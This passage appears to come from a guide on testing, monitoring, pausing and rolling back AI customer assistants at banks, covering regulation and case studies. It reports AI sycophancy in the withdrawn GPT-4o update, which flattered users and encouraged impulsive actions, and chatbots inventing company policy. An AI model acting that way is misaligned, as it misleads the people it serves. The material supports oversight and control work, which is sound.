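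A bank can still use the structure of SR 26-2 for its assistant by combining an independent challenge to the test results with human grading and a small pilot. That would leave a record of what the bank knew and why it decided to launch, though it would not guarantee an examiner's approval.

### Singapore's phased guidelines

By contrast, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents. The invented bank's assistant would therefore fall under the same guidelines as its credit-scoring model.

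MAS lets institutions decide how best to meet its expectations, given the nature and scale of their AI use, and does not set pass marks. Boards and senior managers have to oversee the risks, decide how much risk they will accept and make clear who is accountable. Institutions also remain accountable for managing the risks of AI from other companies, such as a model that a bank rents.

The expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027. Institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on their own capabilities and on controls over an AI system's life cycle. The later group includes the expectations most relevant to testing, because the life cycle covers development and launch.

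This order makes sense for a bank that does not yet know what AI it uses, because it has to list its systems and rank their risks before deciding how thoroughly to test each one. It would still be a mistake for the invented bank to launch its assistant in January 2028 and leave the testing until October, because the assistant could make a customer a wrong promise in February, whichever section of the guidelines is in force.

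MAS consulted on a draft of these expectations from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, and respondents strongly supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. On 20 March 2026, MAS published a handbook with case studies on putting AI risk management into practice. A group of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, helped develop it. The Association of Banks in Singapore posted a separate handbook on guardrails four days later.

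Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agentic AI, so a bank that builds an agent now should make the agent's limits and approval steps easy to change.

### Existing rules and live testing in the UK

The UK's financial regulators have not written separate rules for AI. Addleshaw Goddard lists existing rules that do apply, including the Consumer Duty, the rules that make senior managers personally accountable, and requirements on outsourcing and on keeping services running. Banks also have to consider SS1/23, a statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises their financial soundness.

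Firms liked the absence of new rules but struggled to work out how the existing ones applied to new situations. Early in 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA responded on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the examples focus on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running).

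The invented bank could test each of these areas. For vulnerable customers, it could check whether the assistant recognises that someone asking for a bank statement is about to be evicted. For accountability, it could ask the responsible senior manager to explain why the daily refund limit is £20,000. For resilience, it could switch off its connection to the model's supplier and see whether customers can still reach staff. The results would help the bank explain how it meets the existing rules, although the FCA did not prescribe these tests.

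The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws its examples from supervision, discussions with industry and the regulator's testing schemes. These real cases help a firm recognise similar mistakes in its own work, but they don't establish how many errors are acceptable. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

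The uncertainty matters because firms may face action if they misjudge what is required. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, the regulator is ready to act against AI failings across the industry. LawFuel also expects more scrutiny, and advises firms to compare each AI use with the published examples and keep evidence of how they meet expectations.

This evidence has to cover more than testing before launch. Freshfields (2026) describes the Mills Review as calling for controls throughout a system's life, including checks on input data quality, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. According to the review, firms will still need controls as models become more capable, because they will delegate more work to them.

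Firms can also work directly with the FCA through AI Live Testing. The regulator and its technical partner, Advai, help participating firms assess AI systems, deploy them in real markets, monitor them in use and manage their risks. Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative* lists the first seven participants as Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl.

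Many of the applications deal directly with consumers. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* lists help with resolving debts, financial advice, complaints handling and support for better spending decisions. A wrong answer in any of these could cost a customer money, so testing them is more useful than testing a tool that summarises internal meetings.

| Date | Step in AI Live Testing |
|---|---|
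| 9 July 2025 | Applications open for the first group |
| 15 September 2025 | Applications close, after an extension |
| October 2025 | Work with the first group begins |
| January 2026 | Applications open for the second group |
| After about 12 months of testing | The FCA publishes an evaluation |

The FCA planned to help two groups of about five to ten firms each, or about twenty firms at most. These firms volunteered, were ready to deploy AI and received advice tailored to their projects, so even if their systems work well, other firms can't assume that their own will. The rest of the industry will benefit mainly if the evaluation describes failures in detail, such as which tests missed a problem that later appeared with customers.

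The FCA's November 2026 expectations for agentic AI also address technology providers and social media platforms. This could help a bank that rents its model, because the bank could cite the same expectations when negotiating with its supplier.

### Fixed pass marks or principles

Anyone can check whether a model meets a fixed threshold. If only 880 of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable, the model fails the Chinese test, whatever its developer argues. Companies that run the same test can compare results, and a small firm without specialists knows what to aim for. A principle such as "act to deliver good outcomes for customers" gives an overconfident team much more room to convince itself that its system is ready.

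Developers can train a model to pass a test if they know its questions. The Chinese standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing the model again. It describes another bank for the formal assessment but doesn't require the two banks to contain different questions. A model that has learned the expected answers may still fail when a user asks about the same subject in different words. Monthly updates to the questions reduce this problem, and a supervisor could reduce it further by keeping some questions secret.

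An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one subject. Suppose a provider's 2,000 test questions include only the required minimum of 20 on privacy and 20 on personal information. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of these 40 questions. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score about 98%, well above the pass mark. For a bank, those may be the most important questions. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would require more questions, because about ten answers per risk are too few to measure a failure rate accurately.

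A national list also omits risks that its writers did not consider. None of the 31 risks specifically covers a refund that the bank's own policy forbids, and a test of raw answers can't detect whether the payment software blocks it. Adding more requirements would not fully solve this, because each product has its own rules and ways to cause harm.

Rules written as principles can accommodate these differences. The UK's Consumer Duty predates most banks' AI assistants, yet it applies to them without amendment. But principles can leave firms uncertain about what they must do, and the industry disagrees about how to reduce that uncertainty. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services firms, reports that some of its members want non-binding examples. Others want the regulator to clarify the rules only where there is evidence of a clearly defined problem. The second group's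 caution is understandable, because compliance departments may copy a regulator's example even where it does not suit their product.

The EU's approach to high-risk systems combines some strengths of both. The provider has to set a pass threshold before testing, so it can't relax the threshold after a bad result without leaving a trace, and it can choose a measure that suits the product. But it can also choose a threshold that is easy to meet. If a lender allowed its model to wrongly reject 40% of reliable applicants, passing the test would prove very little. Someone with no stake in the launch therefore needs to challenge the threshold itself, as the US guidance recommends for statistical models.

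Fixed national marks are most useful for harms that every public service should avoid, such as threats or incitement to violence, where a common set of questions makes sense. For refunds, fees and account data, the invented bank's supervisor would learn more by asking what marks the bank set for itself, when it set them and why. The supervisor could then pick 100 conversations at random and check whether the bank had graded them correctly.

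## Monitoring, pausing and rolling back

Between scheduled rounds of testing, the hypothetical bank has to keep counting the assistant's failures in live use. It also has to decide in advance how many failures will lead it to pause the assistant or roll back to an earlier version.

### What to watch

The bank's filter catches 90% of violations, so about 50 of the 500 a day reach customers. Few of those customers will complain, since someone who wanted a fund recommendation may be pleased to get one. The bank therefore has to look for these violations itself, so it reviews a random 20,000 conversations a day, a fifth of the total, and normally finds 10 violations.

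At two minutes each, reading 20,000 conversations would take 667 hours, a day's work for about 83 full-time employees. An AI judge therefore reads them all, and people check only the ones it flags. For simplicity, this example uses a judge that finds every violation in the sample. A real judge would miss some, but the daily count would still be useful as long as the judge missed the same share every day. If the bank replaces the judge, the count can fall even though the assistant is no better, so the bank should run both judges on the same conversations for a few weeks.

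The people who check the flags can also get worse at it. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported that bank leaders are starting to worry about employees who overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right. The bank can test these reviewers with invented violations, as it does with refund requests.

Other measures catch different faults. The figures here are illustrative.

| Measure | Normal day | Trigger | What a change may mean |
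|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found in reviewed conversations | 10 | 20 | The assistant or its filter has got worse |
| Conversations the filter blocks | 1,445 | Below 1,000 or above 2,000 | The filter has stopped running, or it misjudges a new subject |
| Refunds paid by the assistant | £6,000 | £10,000 | A fault or a fraud |
| Refund requests handed to staff | 500 | 750 | The fee software can no longer settle routine cases |
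| Complaints about the assistant | 40 | 70 | Customers have noticed something the reviewers missed |

A fall in the number of blocks can be more serious than a rise, because a filter that has crashed blocks nothing, and the chart looks the same as on a day when there was little to block. Complaints arrive late, since a customer may wait a week for a promised refund before asking where it is.

IBM recommends also tracking attempted prompt injections, response times, supplier faults and how often customers get the fallback. It advises firms to log the prompt, model version and retrieved documents behind each answer, and to link these records to complaints. Firms have little settled practice to copy beyond such lists. NIST, the US standards institute, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the research. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI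 Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), mostly lists gaps and open questions.

### Fixing a trigger in advance

Even if nothing changes, reviewers will find 7 violations on some days and 14 on others. If the bank waits to see a high count before deciding what it means, someone can always argue for waiting another day. It should choose the trigger first, using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that happen independently. If the average count is *λ*, the probability of finding exactly *k* violations is:

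P(*k*) = *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup> *λ*<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ *k*!

If the bank pauses when reviewers find 20 or more violations in a day, an average of 10 would cause a false alarm on 0.35% of days, or about once in 290 days. If the violation rate doubles, the average becomes 20 and the count reaches the trigger on 53% of days, so the bank would have a 95% chance of noticing within four days.

| Pause at | False alarm, on average | Doubled rate caught on |
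|---|---|---|
| 16 violations | Once in 21 days | 84% of days |
| 18 | Once in 70 days | 70% |
| 20 | Once in 290 days | 53% |
| 22 | Once in nearly 4 years | 36% |

Sample size matters as much as the trigger. If the bank reviewed only 2,000 conversations a day, it would normally find one violation. A trigger of five would give false alarms about as rarely as before, but it would catch a doubled rate on only one day in 19.

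A daily trigger also misses slow deterioration. Meghji's *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* describes the worst case as a model that drifts and makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months while nobody measures them. If the bank's violation rate rose by 50%, the daily trigger would go off on one day in eight. A second trigger on the weekly total works better. The total is normally 70, and a trigger set at 95 would give a false alarm about once in seven years but detect a 50% increase in about 85% of weeks.

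These figures assume that violations are independent and that the average is the same every day. Real traffic is less regular. If half the days averaged 7 violations and half averaged 13, perhaps because of payday, the overall average would still be 10, but the daily trigger would give a false alarm about once every 47 days. A single wrong document can also cause a dozen identical violations in one afternoon. The bank should check its trigger against a few months of its own counts before relying on the formula.

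False alarms also become more frequent as the bank adds triggers. Five independent triggers that each misfire once in 290 days would together produce a false alarm about every 58 days.

Some events justify a pause without statistical analysis. The payment software should never send a refund to a stranger's account, so a single case should stop the refund tool.

### Stopping one part or everything

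A kill switch is a control that stops a system, or one of its functions, at once. Petronella Tech's *From Table Stakes to Tabletop*, a guide from an IT company, recommends building several, each limited to the smallest part that contains the harm. The invented bank could have four:

| What stops | How | Who may order it | What customers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | The payment software refuses every refund request from the assistant | An automatic trigger, or any employee on duty | Answers as usual, with refunds from staff |
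| One topic | Software hands every question about investments to staff | The owner of the rule, or the duty manager | An adviser |
| One customer group | Conversations in one language bypass the assistant | The duty manager, who informs compliance | Staff who speak the language |
| The whole assistant | The website stops sending messages to the model | The duty manager, without further approval | A fixed menu, and staff for urgent cases |

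Stopping a tool is the most reliable of these, because one program handles every request and can refuse them all. Stopping a topic is less reliable, because software first has to recognise the topic. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google removed its AI-written summaries from two searches about the normal range for liver tests, after The Guardian found misleading health information in the feature. But slightly reworded searches could still produce summaries, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. The bank should therefore test a topic stop with many wordings, and expect some questions to get through.

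Pausing a feature for one group of users is similarly difficult, because the company may misidentify who belongs to the group. Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reports that Meta decided in January to halt teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. The pause covered users who had given a minor's birthday and users whom age-prediction software flagged as likely teenagers. Such software will miss some teenagers and block some adults. Meta limited the pause to the characters, so teenagers could still use its general AI assistant.

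A narrow stop is also much cheaper than stopping the whole assistant. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's daily conversations concern investments, and all 50 violations that normally get through are among them. At £38 each, those violations cost £1,900 a day. Handing all 2,000 conversations to staff at £1 each would cost £2,000, so the stop is not worthwhile on a normal day. If the violation rate doubles, the violations cost £3,800 and the stop saves money. Stopping the whole assistant would cost £100,000 a day in staff time, far more than the violations do. The bank should do that only if it cannot locate the harm, or if the harm is too serious to weigh against staff costs, such as showing customers each other's accounts.

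### A support tool that Meta switched off

In 2026, Meta had to stop an AI-assisted customer-service tool that helped people who were locked out of Instagram. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains that users could ask the tool to email a password reset link. Because of a bug in separate code, the system did not check that the address receiving the link belonged to the account, so attackers could have links for other people's accounts sent to themselves. They could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

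Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks. It also cancelled every reset link the faulty code had produced, since attackers could otherwise have kept using the links they already had, even with the tool switched off. Meta then required a security check before anyone could log in to the affected accounts, and promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool.

The breach was stopped quickly once it was discovered, but it had begun on 17 April, more than six weeks earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* gives the number of people potentially affected as 20,225, or about 460 a day over 44 days. This is an upper limit because some may have reset their own passwords.

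Meta maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended". This is plausible in a narrow sense, because the check was missing from ordinary code, but the distinction hardly matters to customers. A daily count of reset links sent to addresses new to an account could have exposed the fault on the first day, because no such links should have been sent.

### Who has the authority to stop it

Corporate Compliance Insights argues that the authority to switch off a bank's AI must be in place before an incident, because a model can repeat the same fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices the pattern. The hypothetical bank should assign that authority to a named person, with a deputy, for every hour of the day. If only a senior executive can stop the assistant, a fault that occurs overnight will continue until someone reaches that executive.

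Pausing the refund tool should be easier than restarting it. A needless pause costs up to £5,000 a day in staff time, while an employee who hesitates to pause the tool can cost the bank £20,000, so the bank should not punish anyone for a false alarm made in good faith. Restarting should require a known cause, a tested fix and the approval of whoever approved the original release.

It is unclear how many banks have prepared for this. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) takes its much-quoted figure from a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance products to banks. The survey covered 230 people who work in US banking, at institutions with assets ranging from under $1 billion to over $50 billion. The 72% combines the 37.83% who were least prepared to report an AI failure to regulators with the 34.35% who were least prepared to use a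 kill switch (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

Wolters Kluwer's announcement does not give the exact survey question. The percentages suggest that each person picked one area from a list, and Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) refers to "weakest preparedness" in the two areas. A respondent could have picked kill switches because the bank's switch was less developed than its other controls, and one who picked another area might work at a bank with no switch. The announcement nevertheless says that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place" for the 34%. The survey shows that 79 of 230 people thought their bank was least prepared to stop a model, but it doesn't show that 72% of banks lack any particular control. Wolters Kluwer also benefits commercially when banks feel unprepared.

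### The fallback

A fallback serves customers while the AI system is stopped. Staff can fill in for a single tool, and about 21 employees could handle the 5,000 daily conversations about refunds. However, staff cannot replace the whole assistant. If 4,000 customers an hour write to the bank and 40 employees can each handle 30 an hour, 2,800 customers will be waiting after one hour, and the last of them will wait more than two hours.

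The bank therefore needs a fixed menu that answers the most common questions from ordinary web pages and lets customers choose "stolen card" or "someone is trying to defraud me" to skip the queue. The bank can offer everyone else a call back. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, a Californian rule will require some businesses to try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call the customer back.

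Staff can take over from the assistant only if they still know how to do the work. If the assistant handles every fee question for two years, employees may forget the refund policy and new ones may never learn it. The bank can keep staff in practice by sending them a small share of ordinary conversations, and by occasionally switching the assistant off for an hour to check that the fallback works.

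### When to fail closed

A control can also become unavailable when the systems it depends on fail. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that keeping AI under control when its infrastructure fails is a harder engineering problem than keeping the model accurate. For each function, the bank has to choose whether to stop when a check is unavailable (fail closed) or continue without it.

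The choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. Refunds and account data should fail closed, because the customer can usually wait and the bank may be unable to reverse the error. A page of branch opening hours can stay up without a filter. Refusing to help a customer report a stolen card could let a thief empty the account, so if the output filter fails, the assistant should stop writing its own answers but still show a fixed message with the fraud team's number and a button that blocks the card.

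The kill switch can fail too. If the payment software checks with a central system whether the refund tool is on and gets no response, it should treat the tool as off. The bank can also give the tool a permit that expires after one minute unless the central system renews it. A broken connection then stops refunds within a minute, even if nobody notices it. But any fault in the central system also stops refunds, so the bank must be able to run the fallback at short notice.

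### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares when a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders. Knight had written new code for it, to go in the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, unused since 2003, and it reused the flag, or on-off marker, that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed shares and signalled it to stop, and nobody retested the function afterwards.

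A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. No one else checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened, seven servers handled orders with the flag properly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. Its loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of the fault.

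Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen showed no limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies at one of its trading desks, but had never added one to the router.

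Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it. Its technicians searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well, and the losses grew faster.

That attempt rolled back only one part of the system. The technicians restored the old code, which had been harmless before the release because no order carried the flag, but they didn't remove the flag. If they had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have cost nothing.

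According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the servers could have prevented the event. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight should have conducted a wider review after an earlier fault in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders.

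### What a rollback must restore

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version known to work. For an AI assistant, that version has at least five parts, and restoring only some of them can produce a combination that nobody has tested.

| Part | What can go wrong if the bank leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Model version | The fault stays, if the new model caused it |
| System prompt | Instructions written for the new model may confuse the old one |
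| Filters and their thresholds | A score of 0.91 from one version of a filter may mean something else from another |
| Retrieved documents | The old model keeps reading the document that caused the error |
| Tool permissions | A tool added with the new release stays available to a model never tested with it |

The bank should give each tested combination one release number and record that number with every conversation. An employee can then restore all five parts with one command, without remembering which prompt went with which filter. IBM recommends setting the criteria for a rollback in advance and automating the rollback, so a firm can isolate a faulty version within minutes. It also recommends releasing changes to a small share of traffic first.

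A rollback should not bring back old policies. If the refund policy changed on 1 October, restoring September's documents would make the assistant promise refunds under the old rules. The bank should restore the assistant's earlier way of searching and reading documents, then load the policies now in force. Records of payments and permissions must also stay current. If a rollback erased the record of Maria Keller's June refund, the fee software would let her have another, and restoring an old list of permissions could give her former husband access to an account he no longer shares.

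A rollback can also fail because the old version no longer works. The supplier may have withdrawn the old model, so the bank's contract should require the supplier to keep the previous version available for some months after each change. The bank can also test a second supplier's model as a reserve, with its own prompt and thresholds. The data may have changed as well. If the new release stores fees in a different format, the old one may misread £12.00 as £1,200. The surest way to find such problems is to practise by rolling back the test system after every release, running the regression set and timing the process.

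### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled back a much larger system in April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the rollback. An update had made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

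The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the figures and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

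The fault was that the model had learned to write answers users liked, so the A/B test, which measured whether users liked the answers, was poorly suited to catching it. Adding more users would only have made the misleading result seem more certain. The testers' impression was vague, but it was the only evidence from a different kind of check.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
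| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI was sensible to change the system prompt first, because this reduced much of the harm during the slower rollback. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A bank whose assistant moves money could not leave a faulty version running that long, so it would need to pause the affected tools until the rollback finished.

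OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the figures look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce small changes along with their known limitations. The company made these commitments within a week of the rollback, and its account includes no evidence of how well they worked. The invented bank could easily adopt the first commitment by requiring a written reply to any tester's objection before launch.

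### Finding which change to undo

OpenAI knew which update to withdraw. Anthropic had a harder time in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, its coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Released | Undone or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Faster answers, but users found them less intelligent |
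| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so the model seemed forgetful |
| An instruction in the system prompt to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The new instruction, which limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, had also passed weeks of testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one by one, and found that the instruction had cut one score by 3%.

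A bank can find the cause of a problem more easily if it releases one change at a time and leaves a random 5% of customers on the previous version for a few weeks. If complaints rise only among customers on the new version, the release is the likely cause. A rise in both groups is more likely to come from something else, such as a new fee. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and plans gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

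### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes what the assistant does next, but it does not recover money that customers have already spent or undo the disclosure of an account balance. The business can also still be held to promises the assistant made. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like company policy. Air Canada would have owed Jake Moffatt the same damages even if it had corrected its chatbot the morning after it misinformed him.

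After a rollback, the bank has to find the customers affected by the fault. Suppose a faulty release ran for two days and promised £30 refunds to customers who weren't entitled to them. Because each conversation carries a release number, staff can pick out the 200,000 conversations from those two days, and an AI judge can search them for promises of a refund. If it finds 300, staff would need ten hours to check them at two minutes each, and honouring them all would cost £9,000. The bank should write to these customers before they ask.

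Some of the refunds may still be within the four-hour hold, and the bank can cancel any of those it had not promised to a customer. It should keep the faulty release's logs, prompts and documents because investigators will need them to find the cause. The bank will also need them if a customer complains six months later about an answer that the restored version would never give.
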